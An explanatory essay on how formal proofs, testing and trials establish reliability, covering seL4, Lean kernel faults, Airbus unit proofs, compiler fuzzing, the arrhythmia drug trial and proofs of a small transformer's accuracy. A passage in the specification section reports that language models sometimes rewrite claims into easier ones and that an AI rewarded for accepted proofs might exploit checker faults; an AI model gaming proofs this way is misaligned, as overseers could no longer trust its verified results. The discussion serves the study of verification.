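A program's text fixes exactly what it computes, whereas engineers have to simplify a wing or a reactor to model it, because nobody can write exact equations for every rivet or steam bubble. Engineers can therefore prove statements about a program that hold for every input. The proof for the larger-of-two program had only two cases, but proofs about real programs have too many cases to work through by hand, so engineers use computers to generate and check them.

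A proof starts with a contract for each function, a self-contained piece of the program. The contract has a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. For the function that returns the larger of a and b, the precondition might be that both are signed 32-bit numbers, and the postcondition that the result is no smaller than either input and equals one of them. A tool works backwards from the postcondition through each path in the code and calculates what must be true for that path to satisfy it. For the path that returns a, the main condition is that whenever a ≥ b, a is at least as large as both inputs. A theorem prover then tries to prove every condition. If someone had planted the line that returns 0 for 1,234,567 and 89, the prover would have to show that 0 is at least 1,234,567, and it would fail.

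A finished proof covers all 2^64 pairs of inputs. But it depends on the specification, a model of the machine that runs the program, and the software that checks the proof, any of which can be wrong.

### Specification, machine and checker

If the engineer forgets to require that the result equal one of the inputs, a function can satisfy the contract by always returning 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit number. No programmer would write this by accident, but a system that looks for the easiest proof might. Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* that language models sometimes rewrite a claim into one that is easier to prove, without showing that the two are equivalent.

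The model of the machine matters most for software that works close to the hardware. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the program that controls how other programs use a computer's memory and processor. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code match a specification. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs take for granted about 1,200 lines of start-up code and, on ARM processors, about 340 lines of assembly code, which is written directly in processor instructions. They also assume that the hardware works as described and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets don't leak doesn't cover timing, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

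The developers originally had to trust the compiler as well, but on some types of processor an automatic tool now proves that the compiled code matches the C code. The developers consider the remaining assumptions much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof. People can review a short list of assumptions far more easily than thousands of lines of code.

But proof checkers do have faults. Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, checks each proof with a small program called a kernel. Lean (2026) describes a fault that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Malicious code running alongside the kernel could make it accept any theorem, although such code could already get around the check in cruder ways. Six days after releasing a fix, Lean's developers released another for a more serious fault, which could also defeat the procedure they recommend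 for checking untrusted proofs.

The second fault came to light when Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance, produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report, according to the account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separate checker called nanoda did not share the fault but had one of its own, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Honest mistakes are unlikely to trigger such faults, but an AI system that gains from having its proofs accepted might search for them.

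Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. When a program requests a piece of text starting at an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition gives an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. This contradiction let the security company "prove" anything, including Fermat's theorem. The checker was not at fault, because the proof used an option that trusts the compiler. Lean lists that option as an extra assumption when a user asks what a proof relies on.

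### Unit proofs at Airbus

Airliner software must satisfy DO-178C, a standard that the aviation industry and its regulators issued in late 2011. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements into high-level requirements for the software, and then into low-level ones that each describe what a single function must do. They write the code, compile it, and test the compiled program against both levels. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

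Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, write that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. But the verification process had a good record. Since the previous version of the standard appeared in 1992, nobody had attributed a death to software that failed to implement its requirements. That record doesn't cover software that correctly implemented the wrong requirements.

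A supplement called DO-333 lets engineers replace some of the tests with formal verification. They can't measure structural coverage for a proof, since nothing runs, so the supplement gives them four other tasks:

1. Prove every requirement, and justify every assumption behind the proofs.
2. Show that the requirements are complete, with an output specified for every input condition.
3. Show that no output depends on an input it shouldn't.
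4. Look for code that serves no requirement.

A contract for the larger-of-two function that covered only the case a ≥ b would fail the second task, however good its proof. Human reviewers do the fourth task, because no practical tool can find every piece of such code. Engineers who prove something about source code must also show that it still holds after compilation, or they can apply formal methods to the compiled program instead. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), the compiled program must then meet the same objectives as before, but engineers must check their verification differently.

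Since 2002, well before the supplement existed, Airbus has used proofs in place of some unit tests, which check one function at a time. The standard at the time made no provision for this, so the company had to agree the approach with the certification authorities. It has used these "unit proofs" for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military aircraft.

An engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract during design, and a proof tool later checks the C function against it. Airbus also analyses the compiler's output. Moy and Ledinot report that even with this extra work, unit proof takes less effort than unit testing, mainly because it makes maintenance easier. The tool can rerun the proof when someone changes the code. With testing alone, on Littlewood's cautious view, every repair resets the count of failure-free runs to zero.

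Airbus still tests how the functions work together, because it writes the high-level requirements in ordinary language, which a proof tool can't use. These integration tests also cover timing and the hardware. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, describes a kind of mistake that unit proofs miss. The tool proves each function with stand-ins for any functions it calls. If one function returns a temperature in Celsius and the function that calls it expects Fahrenheit, both can satisfy their own contracts and the combination will still be wrong.

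Souyris and colleagues also want to keep many of the tests because running the software on an aircraft's computers reveals faults in the computers themselves. A new aircraft often has newly designed computers, and a company that replaced too many software tests with proofs would find the hardware faults later.

By 2018 Airbus was combining proof and testing within the same program. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues) describes a process in which engineers either prove or test each function and record the choice in a configuration file. In early use on two medium-sized projects, they could prove about 90% of the code. The tools completed about 90% of the proofs automatically once engineers had supplied loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a program repeats a loop. The engineers tested the remaining functions, such as those in assembly code or unusual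 C. Airbus had not reached its target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75%, but it expected a productivity gain of 50%.

Dassault Aviation has experimented with replacing human analysis with proofs. Its engineers had found it costly and inconclusive to test whether abnormal inputs could violate a few hundred assumptions inside its flight-control software, so they had been arguing by hand that this could not happen. Proof tools now check those assumptions, about 85% of them by calculating the range of values each variable can take.

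### Where testers found the bugs

Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the others, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

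One of these compilers was CompCert. Its developers had proved that its middle stages, which optimise a program and translate it step by step, preserve the program's meaning. Yang and colleagues found six wrong-code bugs in its front end, which reads in the source code and which the proofs did not then cover. In one case, CompCert treated −1 as larger than 1. The same confusion between signed and unsigned numbers could make the larger-of-two program fail on a real machine.

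Two more bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the size limit of a 16-bit field. CompCert therefore produced code with numbers too large for the field. The assembler, which handles the next step of translation, rejected that code.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages, although they found them in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's developers responded to the bugs found elsewhere in it partly by extending the proofs to cover the kind of code that had gone wrong. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no wrong-code errors in the development version.

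Csmith didn't generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion, so the experiment provides no evidence about how CompCert handles them. Testing and repair also greatly improved compilers that had no proofs. Version 1.9 of the LLVM compiler produced wrong code for about 0.2% of a million random programs, and version 2.8 for about 0.0002%, though the rate reached 7.5% in between.

Proofs cover a smaller share of a system when its programs communicate with other machines. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that coordinate several computers over a network, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications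 or the tests that accompanied them.

Many of the bugs came from false assumptions about the software's environment. Verdi's developers assumed that each request would arrive in one piece, so a server crashed when it received only part of one. Chapar's proved algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over one that could lose or duplicate messages. IronFleet's specification allowed the system to execute the same request twice. Two faults in IronFleet's verification tools were potentially worse, because they could make the tools accept incorrect programs.

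Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They found none, although mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. The 16 bugs they did find were in components that typically have only a few hundred lines of code. They built a testing toolkit for those components, and it detects 13 of the 16. Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are too few to give a reliable rate for other systems, but testers can use them to decide where to look first.

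AI systems can now write both a program and its proof. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. On its own, this theorem would also hold for a program that left files unchanged, but lean-zip's other proofs cover the details of the compression format. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* tested lean-zip by removing the theorems and documentation, so that Anthropic's Claude would not know the code came with proofs, and then having Claude attack the code.

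Claude spent about 19 hours running the program on more than 105 million deliberately awkward inputs. It found no memory faults in the proved code, but found two problems elsewhere. The first was in the unproved code that opens archives. Given a 156-byte file whose stated size was exabytes, this code tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The second was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. When a program requested a block of memory close to the largest size a 64-bit number can express, adding a few bytes made the total wrap round to a small number, so the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes for far more data.

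These inputs came from a tool designed to find crashes, not from ordinary use, so the 105 million runs don't give a failure rate. Claude was also looking mainly for crashes and memory faults, and might have missed a wrong output that looked harmless.

### Adding tests to a proof

To combine a proof with test results, engineers need a number for the confidence the proof gives them. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, use the probability of perfection, the probability that a program has no fault that could ever make it fail. A perfect program meets its users' real requirements, which is a higher standard than matching a written specification. Any particular program either has a fault or doesn't, so the probability describes how confident an assessor can be that it has none.

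A perfect program never fails, so the probability that a program will run without failing is at least the probability that it is perfect. Bertolino and Strigini give the example of an airliner type with 400 aircraft, each flying 300 times a year for 30 years, which makes 3.6 million flights. A critical program that fails once in 10 million flights has about a 70% chance of completing them all without failing. To raise this to 90%, the failure rate would have to be about one in 34 million. By the 3/p rule, showing that would take about 100 million flights without a failure. An assessor with good grounds for a 90% probability of perfection would reach the same 90% without those test flights.

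Bev Littlewood and John Rushby later applied the idea to systems with two channels, such as a complicated controller with a simple shut-off as a backup. If the controller fails on one demand in a thousand and the shut-off has a one-in-ten chance of containing any fault, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in ten thousand. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the shut-off has a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives.

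Tests and a probability of perfection can also support each other for a single program. Let q be the probability that the program is perfect before testing, and suppose it then passes n tests drawn from the operational profile. A faulty program that fails on each run with probability p will pass all n tests and then fail on the next run with probability

p(1 − p)^n

This is small both when p is large, because the tests would almost certainly have caught the fault, and when p is tiny, because the next run will almost certainly succeed. It is largest when p = 1/(n + 1), and even then it is less than 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718. The chance that the program is faulty, passes every test and then fails is therefore at most (1 − q)/(e·n), whatever the fault.

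The chance of passing every test is at least q, because a perfect program always passes. Dividing the first number by the second gives the expected probability that a program with n clean tests fails on its next run. It is at most

(1 − q) / (q·e·n)

With q = 0.9 and n = 1,000, this is about 4 in 100,000. An observer who starts by treating every failure probability as equally plausible gets 1/(n + 2), or about 1 in 1,000.

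The 90% figure is not enough without tests, because it leaves open a 10% chance that the program fails every time. Bertolino and Strigini mention the guidance software of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test would have exposed it.

The same reasoning gives better than even odds of surviving another thousand hours after a thousand clean ones. If a faulty program has probability x of surviving a thousand runs, the probability that it survives the first thousand and fails in the second is x(1 − x), which is at most a quarter. With q = 0.9, the chance of failure in the next thousand runs is therefore at most a quarter of 0.1/0.9, or 2.8%, so the chance of survival is at least 97%. The chance of surviving the next ten thousand is at least 92%, compared with 9% for the observer who started without a view.

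The benefit grows quickly with q:

| Probability of perfection before testing (q) | Highest expected failure probability after 1,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed for one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,700 | 370 million |
| 0.9 | 1 in 24,000 | 41 million |
| 0.99 | 1 in 270,000 | 3.7 million |

An observer with no initial view of a program's reliability would need about a billion tests without a failure to put its chance of failing the next test at one in a billion. With Butler and Finelli's 10,000 flight computers, each making ten-hour flights, that would take 114 years. If the observer were initially 90% confident that the program was perfect (q = 0.9), it would take less than five years. But a single failure would prove that the program was not perfect, and the bound behind the shorter time would no longer apply.

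### Where the 90% comes from

The calculation is simple, but it needs a justified value of q. The tests can't provide one, because a thousand runs will almost certainly miss a fault that causes one failure in a billion. Bertolino and Strigini think a probability of perfection above 90% is plausible in two situations. In the first, the program is extremely simple, such as a few lines that compare a sensor reading with a threshold, and people have checked it very carefully. In the second, the claim concerns only one kind of failure, and someone has formally proved that the program can't fail in that way.

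Even a formal proof relies on the specification, the model of the machine and the checker. If each independently has a 97% chance of containing no mistake that matters, the chance that all three are free of such mistakes, q, is about 91%. If each has a 90% chance, q is about 73%.

Bertolino and Strigini would estimate q from experience by counting how many similar programs, developed and verified in the same way, turned out to have faults. They say that the statistics are not difficult, but that nobody was collecting the numbers. An assessor would need 29 earlier programs, all perfect, for 95% confidence that at least 90% of such programs are perfect. Nobody can observe that a program is perfect, only that no one has found a fault in it so far.

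The studies of CompCert, the three distributed systems and lean-zip give a rough idea of what such a count might show. The testers found at least one fault in each of the five systems, counting faults in specifications and tools. If each complete system had a 90% chance of being perfect, the chance of all five having faults would be one in 100,000. The proved parts did much better, and the testers found none of the faults they were looking for in them. But five successes out of five give 95% confidence only that at least 55% of such parts are free of those faults. A team following DO-178C may well produce better software than these research prototypes, but it would need its own count to show this.

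A mistake in the requirements can undermine both q and the tests. A tester who judges the outputs by the same mistaken specification as the proof will pass every run, so n will grow without revealing the mistake. To find it, someone has to judge the results by what the user needs, for example by checking whether the boiler shuts off in time.

A proof can remain valid after a change in use that makes old tests irrelevant. The boiler controller's old tests don't apply in the cold store, but a proof still does unless its precondition excluded negative temperatures. A proof that covers those temperatures also holds when an attacker chooses the inputs.

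An assessor can defend a high q more easily by narrowing the claim. It is much easier to argue that a controller will never leave the burner on above the limit than that all its software is perfect, because only a small part of the code can cause that failure. AI agents might also help supply the missing statistics. If the same agents wrote and proved several hundred similar programs, testers could try to break them all and count how many had faults. The result would apply only to programs of that kind, and a new version of the agents might need a new count.

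## Why does medicine demand trials even when the mechanism seems understood?

Doctors have only a partial account of how the body works, whereas a programmer can read every instruction in a program. Since the 1940s, doctors have checked their account with randomised controlled trials, which assign patients at random to receive either a treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill) or the usual care. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their outcomes differ by more than luck can explain, the treatment caused the difference. Most treatments that reach a trial have a plausible mechanism, so the results also show how often reasoning from mechanisms goes wrong.

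### Extra heartbeats and sudden death

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system. Many survivors have extra beats, in which one of the main pumping chambers contracts too early. In the 1980s doctors knew that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs, including encainide and flecainide, that suppressed the beats. Since an extra beat can set off a fatal rhythm, they reasoned that suppressing the beats would save lives.

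The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute tested this in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400. Patients qualified if they had at least six extra heartbeats an hour and had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient, and only patients whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug entered the main trial. They were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

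In April 1989 the trial's safety board reviewed the results so far, and the institute stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide. Patients had been in the trial for ten months on average. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final totals for the two drugs, which break down as follows:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
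|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% among patients on the drugs and 3.5% among those on placebo. If the drugs had made no difference, the chance of a gap this large would have been less than one in a thousand. Yet doctors would have been unlikely to notice the harm in ordinary practice. A doctor who gave the drugs to 20 such patients would have expected about 1.7 deaths in ten months, instead of 0.7 without them, which is too small a difference to recognize from experience.

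The reasoning was that the drugs suppress the extra beats and that suppressing the beats prevents deaths. Doctors had confirmed the first step in every patient before randomisation, but the second was wrong. The beats did predict death, but that didn't mean removing them with these drugs would prevent it. The trial can't show whether the beats were only a sign of a damaged heart or did some harm that the drugs' own harm outweighed.

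The investigators could not explain the extra deaths. Non-fatal rhythm problems were equally common in both groups, so there was no obvious warning. A 2025 review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*, reports that researchers attribute the deaths to scarred heart muscle and muscle still short of blood. Both drugs slow electrical signals through the heart, and in damaged muscle a slowed signal can circle back and re-excite tissue that has just recovered.

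A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial because its early results looked better. In the next phase, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 of 660 without it. The trial ended early, in 1991.

Philosophers often cite this case to show that statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanism, but the philosopher Bennett Holman disagrees. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* reports that he sees it as a case of massive bias caused by drug companies' financial interests, and thinks it gives no sufficient reason to prefer one kind of evidence over the other. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. A doctor who took those data seriously would have had mechanistic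 reasons to expect both harm and benefit, but it would still have taken a trial to find out which effect was larger.

Guidelines then extended the trial's result to many kinds of heart disease it had not studied, such as thickened heart muscle, and came to discourage flecainide and similar drugs in those patients too. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, calls this a major error of interpretation. Treatment has also changed since the trial, in which only 19% of patients had had a blocked artery reopened with a catheter and another 19% had had bypass surgery. If scars and poor blood supply caused the deaths, patients without either may be safe on flecainide, but this is another prediction from mechanism and also needs testing.

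### How often promising drugs fail

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association, tracked drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. Of those that entered phase III, the last and largest stage of trials before approval, 57.8% led to an application for approval. The other 42% stopped there, although nearly all had done well enough in laboratories, animals and smaller human trials to justify the expense. Of the programmes that entered phase II, where companies usually test for the first time whether a drug works in patients, only 28.9% got through. Some companies stop for commercial reasons or because of side effects, so the failure rates overstate how often the proposed mechanism was wrong.

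Better evidence about mechanism improves the odds. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics links its target to the disease. The trade association found that 7.9% of drugs entering human trials won approval. Multiplying that by 2.6 gives about 20%, so most of the drugs would still fail. By contrast, *From Signal to Certainty* reports that chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, has the lowest estimated success rate of 11 major disease areas, and attributes this partly to an incomplete understanding of the disease and poor laboratory models of it.

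### Generic tablets without human studies

Regulators sometimes let companies skip a human study. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a tablet normally gives the copy and the original to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measures the drug in their blood. The two tablets are bioequivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of their average blood levels lies between 80% and 125%.

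In 1995 Gordon Amidon and colleagues set out when laboratory measurements could predict the result. They started from a simple law for how fast a drug crosses each patch of gut wall:

rate of absorption = permeability × concentration at the gut wall

Permeability depends on the drug and the gut, so it is the same for the copy and the original. If both tablets also produce the same concentration in the gut over time, the body must absorb the drug in the same way from each. The only remaining question is how the tablets dissolve, which researchers can measure in a laboratory.

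The current international guideline, ICH M9, turns this into specific conditions. The highest single dose must dissolve in 250 millilitres of liquid, about a glass, across the range of acidity from the stomach to the small intestine. If the drug is highly permeable, meaning that the body absorbs at least 85% of it, both tablets must release at least 85% of their contents within 15 minutes, or within 30 if their release curves closely match. A tablet that dissolves this fast behaves much like a drink of the dissolved drug.

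A less permeable drug can also qualify, but only if both tablets meet the 15-minute limit and have nearly the same inactive ingredients. Some of those ingredients, such as the sweetener sorbitol, can change how much of a drug the gut absorbs. The guideline excludes drugs whose harmful dose is close to their effective dose.

Companies still measure solubility and permeability, and test both tablets in three liquids of different acidity. But they don't have to show again that the drug works, because the original manufacturer's trials already did. The waiver resembles the radome case, in which a manufacturer only has to show that an antenna doesn't change the result of an earlier flight test.

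### Doses from a model of the body

Companies also use models to choose doses for people they haven't studied. A physiologically based pharmacokinetic model treats the body as a set of organs connected by blood flow. For an organ that doesn't break the drug down, the basic equation is

V × (dC/dt) = Q × (C_in − C/K)

Here C is the drug's concentration in the organ, V the organ's volume, Q the blood flow through it and C_in the drug's concentration in the arriving blood. K is the ratio of the concentration in the organ to that in the blood leaving it. The equation means only that the drug accumulates at the rate it flows in minus the rate it flows out. For the liver, modellers add a term for the enzymes that destroy the drug. They know the organ sizes and blood flows from physiology, and measure most of the drug's properties in the laboratory.

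Regulators used such a model for the cancer drug ibrutinib, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2013. The enzyme CYP3A breaks ibrutinib down, and some other medicines block this enzyme. When volunteers took ibrutinib with ketoconazole, a strong blocker, their exposure to ibrutinib rose 24-fold. Nobody had yet measured the effect of moderate blockers, such as the antibiotic erythromycin, but the model predicted a six- to ninefold rise. On that basis, the drug's label recommended a lower dose for patients taking a moderate blocker.

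The modellers had measured exposure to the drug with no blocker and with a strong one, and were estimating the effect of blockers of intermediate strength. A later study in patients found that erythromycin raised exposure only about threefold, so the prediction was in the right direction but probably too high. Dosing based on it would protect patients from an overdose but might give them too little. The model also predicted only the amount of drug in the blood, while clinical trials showed how much patients need and can tolerate.

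### A treatment for one infant

Some patients have a mutation so rare that nobody could assemble a trial. In 2025 doctors reported treating a baby known as KJ, who had severe CPS1 deficiency. People with this condition lack a working liver enzyme that helps clear ammonia, which the body produces when it breaks down protein. About half of infants with the severe form die. To correct KJ's mutation, the team built a base editor, which changes one letter of DNA. Its RNA guide leads its enzyme to the right place, and fatty particles carry both to the liver. According to *Advances in CRISPR Base Editing*, the researchers tested the editor in cells, mice and monkeys, and went from diagnosis to treatment in about seven months.

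In the seven weeks after the first of two infusions, KJ tolerated more protein and needed half as much of the medicine that removes excess nitrogen. He also got through viral illnesses of the kind that can raise ammonia to dangerous levels. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* stresses that this is one patient's experience, not evidence that such treatments work in general.

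Vinay Prasad and Martin Makary, then senior officials at the FDA, used KJ's case to introduce a new route to approval in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway* (2025). They set five criteria, which the agency repeated in a February 2026 draft, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework*. The disease must have a known genetic or molecular cause, and the treatment must act on that cause or close to it. Doctors must know how untreated patients fare. The developer must confirm that the treatment reached its target, and patients must get better.

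The last criterion requires a result in patients, so a good explanation is not enough, despite the name "plausible mechanism". Under the draft, the agency still expects one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation. The control can be the record of untreated patients or the patient's own condition before treatment, instead of a randomised group. Evidence about mechanism counts as confirmation. Developers must also show that the mutation causes the disease, explain why a randomised trial is not feasible, and check for edits made in the wrong places. The agency will probably require them to keep collecting safety data after approval.

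A comparison with untreated patients can be convincing if the effect is large. Suppose that half of untreated infants die by a certain age. One treated infant surviving to that age is weak evidence, because half would survive without treatment. Five in a row would survive by luck alone only about 3% of the time. Ropes & Gray (2025), a law firm, reports that the officials wanted success in several consecutive patients before approval. However, the calculation assumes that treated infants would otherwise have fared like those in the records. KJ had already outlived many infants with his condition when his treatment began at about seven months, so his tolerance of protein was more informative than his survival.

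Knowledge of the mechanism can replace a trial at a later stage. Different patients may have different mutations in the same gene, and a developer can often correct each one by changing only the guide. Under the February draft, a developer could add a guide for a mutation that nobody in the trial had, based on laboratory evidence that the guide edits the right place and on tests for unintended edits elsewhere. A second draft, FDA's *Individualized Human Genome Editing Products* (2026), followed in October. According to *One BLA, Multiple Variants*, a summary by the Michigan industry association MichBio, developers would define in advance which parts may vary and within what limits. A new version within those limits would count as a manufacturing change. Each combination of guide and editor would still need its own tests for unintended edits. According to the summary, the draft also does not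 automatically establish that laboratory findings predict what happens to patients.

People disagree about how widely the FDA's plausible mechanism framework should apply. In Penn LDI's *Refining FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), Holly Fernandez Lynch and Steven Joffe support it for mutations found in one or a few people. They object to FDA leaders' public talk of extending it to more common diseases, which could lower the agency's standards. For a common disease, researchers can usually find enough patients for a randomised trial. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Plausible Mechanism Framework May Exclude Patients It Aims To Help* reports that patient groups, by contrast, fear many rare diseases are too poorly documented to meet the requirement for good records of untreated patients.

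*Do the math*, a 2026 article, welcomes the framework but distinguishes plausibility, which is whether a biological story makes sense, from causality, which is whether the treatment produced the outcome. The story about extra heartbeats, for example, was plausible.

### Mechanism and correlation

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need evidence of both a correlation, such as fewer deaths among treated patients, and a mechanism that could produce it. A correlation alone may come from chance or a hidden common cause. Researchers can't rely on a mechanism alone either, because another mechanism may cancel out its effect, as may have happened with the arrhythmia drugs. On this view, doctors in the 1980s lacked half of the evidence they needed to conclude that the drugs prevented deaths. They had a correlation between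 extra beats and death, but not between taking the drugs and fewer deaths.

Critics reply that medicine has good examples of causal knowledge without a mechanism. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors in a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Deaths among the mothers fell from about 11% in 1846 to about 1% in 1848. Many doctors rejected his conclusion, partly because they saw no believable way for hands to carry the disease, and mothers died because doctors waited for one. Phyllis Illari has defended a weaker reading of Russo and Williamson, in which researchers need evidence that some mechanism exists, but not of its details. That answers the objection, but it is a much weaker requirement. A well-run trial already provides some evidence that a mechanism exists, because something must have caused the difference between the groups.

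Jeremy Howick, who co-wrote the comparison of the nutrition programmes in India and Bangladesh, accepts that mechanistic reasoning can support a treatment by itself, but only if it meets two conditions. The chain from treatment to outcome must have no missing links, and the reasoning must account for biological mechanisms being complex and not always behaving the same way. He thinks few arguments in medicine meet these conditions.

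The argument for the arrhythmia drugs looked short only because its second link, from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths, covered nearly everything that happens in a diseased heart. The claim was also very broad, since almost anything a drug does to the body can affect survival, and it held only if the drugs had no other important effect. By contrast, the claim for a generic tablet is only that it behaves like the original. Laboratories measure both steps involved, the tablet dissolving and its contents crossing the gut wall. Any unknown effect the drug has on the heart is present in both versions, so the comparison is still correct.

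The dosing model makes a broader claim, because it predicts a blood level that nobody has measured. But relatively few processes affect that level, and physiologists know most of them. In gene editing, only a few steps lead from the corrected DNA letter to the working enzyme. Safety is harder to deduce, because an edit in the wrong place might cause cancer years later, so the FDA asks for separate tests of each new guide. The extrapolator's circle is the difficulty of knowing that a new case resembles the old ones without testing it. This is also less of a problem here, because developers design each new version to differ from the tested ones in a single known part.

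### Accuracy without explanation

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, draws on medicine's record to argue against the view that doctors should avoid AI systems nobody can explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades and still aren't sure why it helps. Medical theories have often been incomplete or wrong, and have led doctors to give useless or harmful treatments. London concludes that medicine is right to value demonstrated accuracy above explanation, and that diagnostic AI systems should also be carefully tested for a specific use.

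The arrhythmia trial supports London, but the comparison with aspirin has a weakness. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, and human biology changes slowly, so a trial's result stays useful for a long time. A diagnostic system depends on scanners, record-keeping and local habits, which can all change within a year. London partly addresses this by requiring that each test apply to a specific use, but someone then has to notice when the use has changed.

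A second reply comes from a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several systems on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could send low-risk patients home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another system produced readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals often sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients most at risk.

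Testing against more of the same records would have confirmed the rule. A randomised trial of the system in use, which London's argument would recommend, might have revealed the danger, but only by harming asthmatic patients in the trial. Reading the rule revealed it without harming anyone. The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because they assumed it had learned the same pattern about asthma and had no way to find out what else it had learned.

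## Can a neural network's accuracy be proved from its weights?

A neural network's weights determine what it computes as exactly as a program's code does, so it is possible in principle to prove how accurate the network is. The simplest proof is to run it on every possible input and count the right answers. This requires no understanding of how the network works, but it is feasible only for tiny networks. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether such an understanding can make the proof shorter, using a network small enough to also check on every input.

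### A network that finds the largest of four numbers

The network receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should return the largest. There are 64^4 possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. The network is a transformer, the type behind today's language models, but with only one layer. Its attention head gives each of the four numbers a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average what the numbers contribute. The last number also makes a small contribution through a direct path that bypasses the head. The total gives each possible answer from 0 to 63 a score, and the network returns the highest-scoring answer.

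The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, or seeds. On average, the copies got 99.92% of sequences right. They then worked out the mechanism in one copy and confirmed it in the others. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number. Because attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. If the largest number is 45 and the next largest is 40, the 45 gets nearly 500 times as much weight.

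The head then copies whichever number gets the most attention, because each number mainly raises the score of the answer equal to itself. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and only one random sequence in 7,000 contains nothing but those numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on order, average accuracy did not fall.

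### Proofs that use the mechanism

Each proof combines a calculation, run on a particular network's weights, with a general argument. The argument shows that, for any network of this design, the calculation never gives a figure above the network's true accuracy. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so the researchers measured length by the number of arithmetic operations. They devised 102 such calculations, which they call proof strategies.

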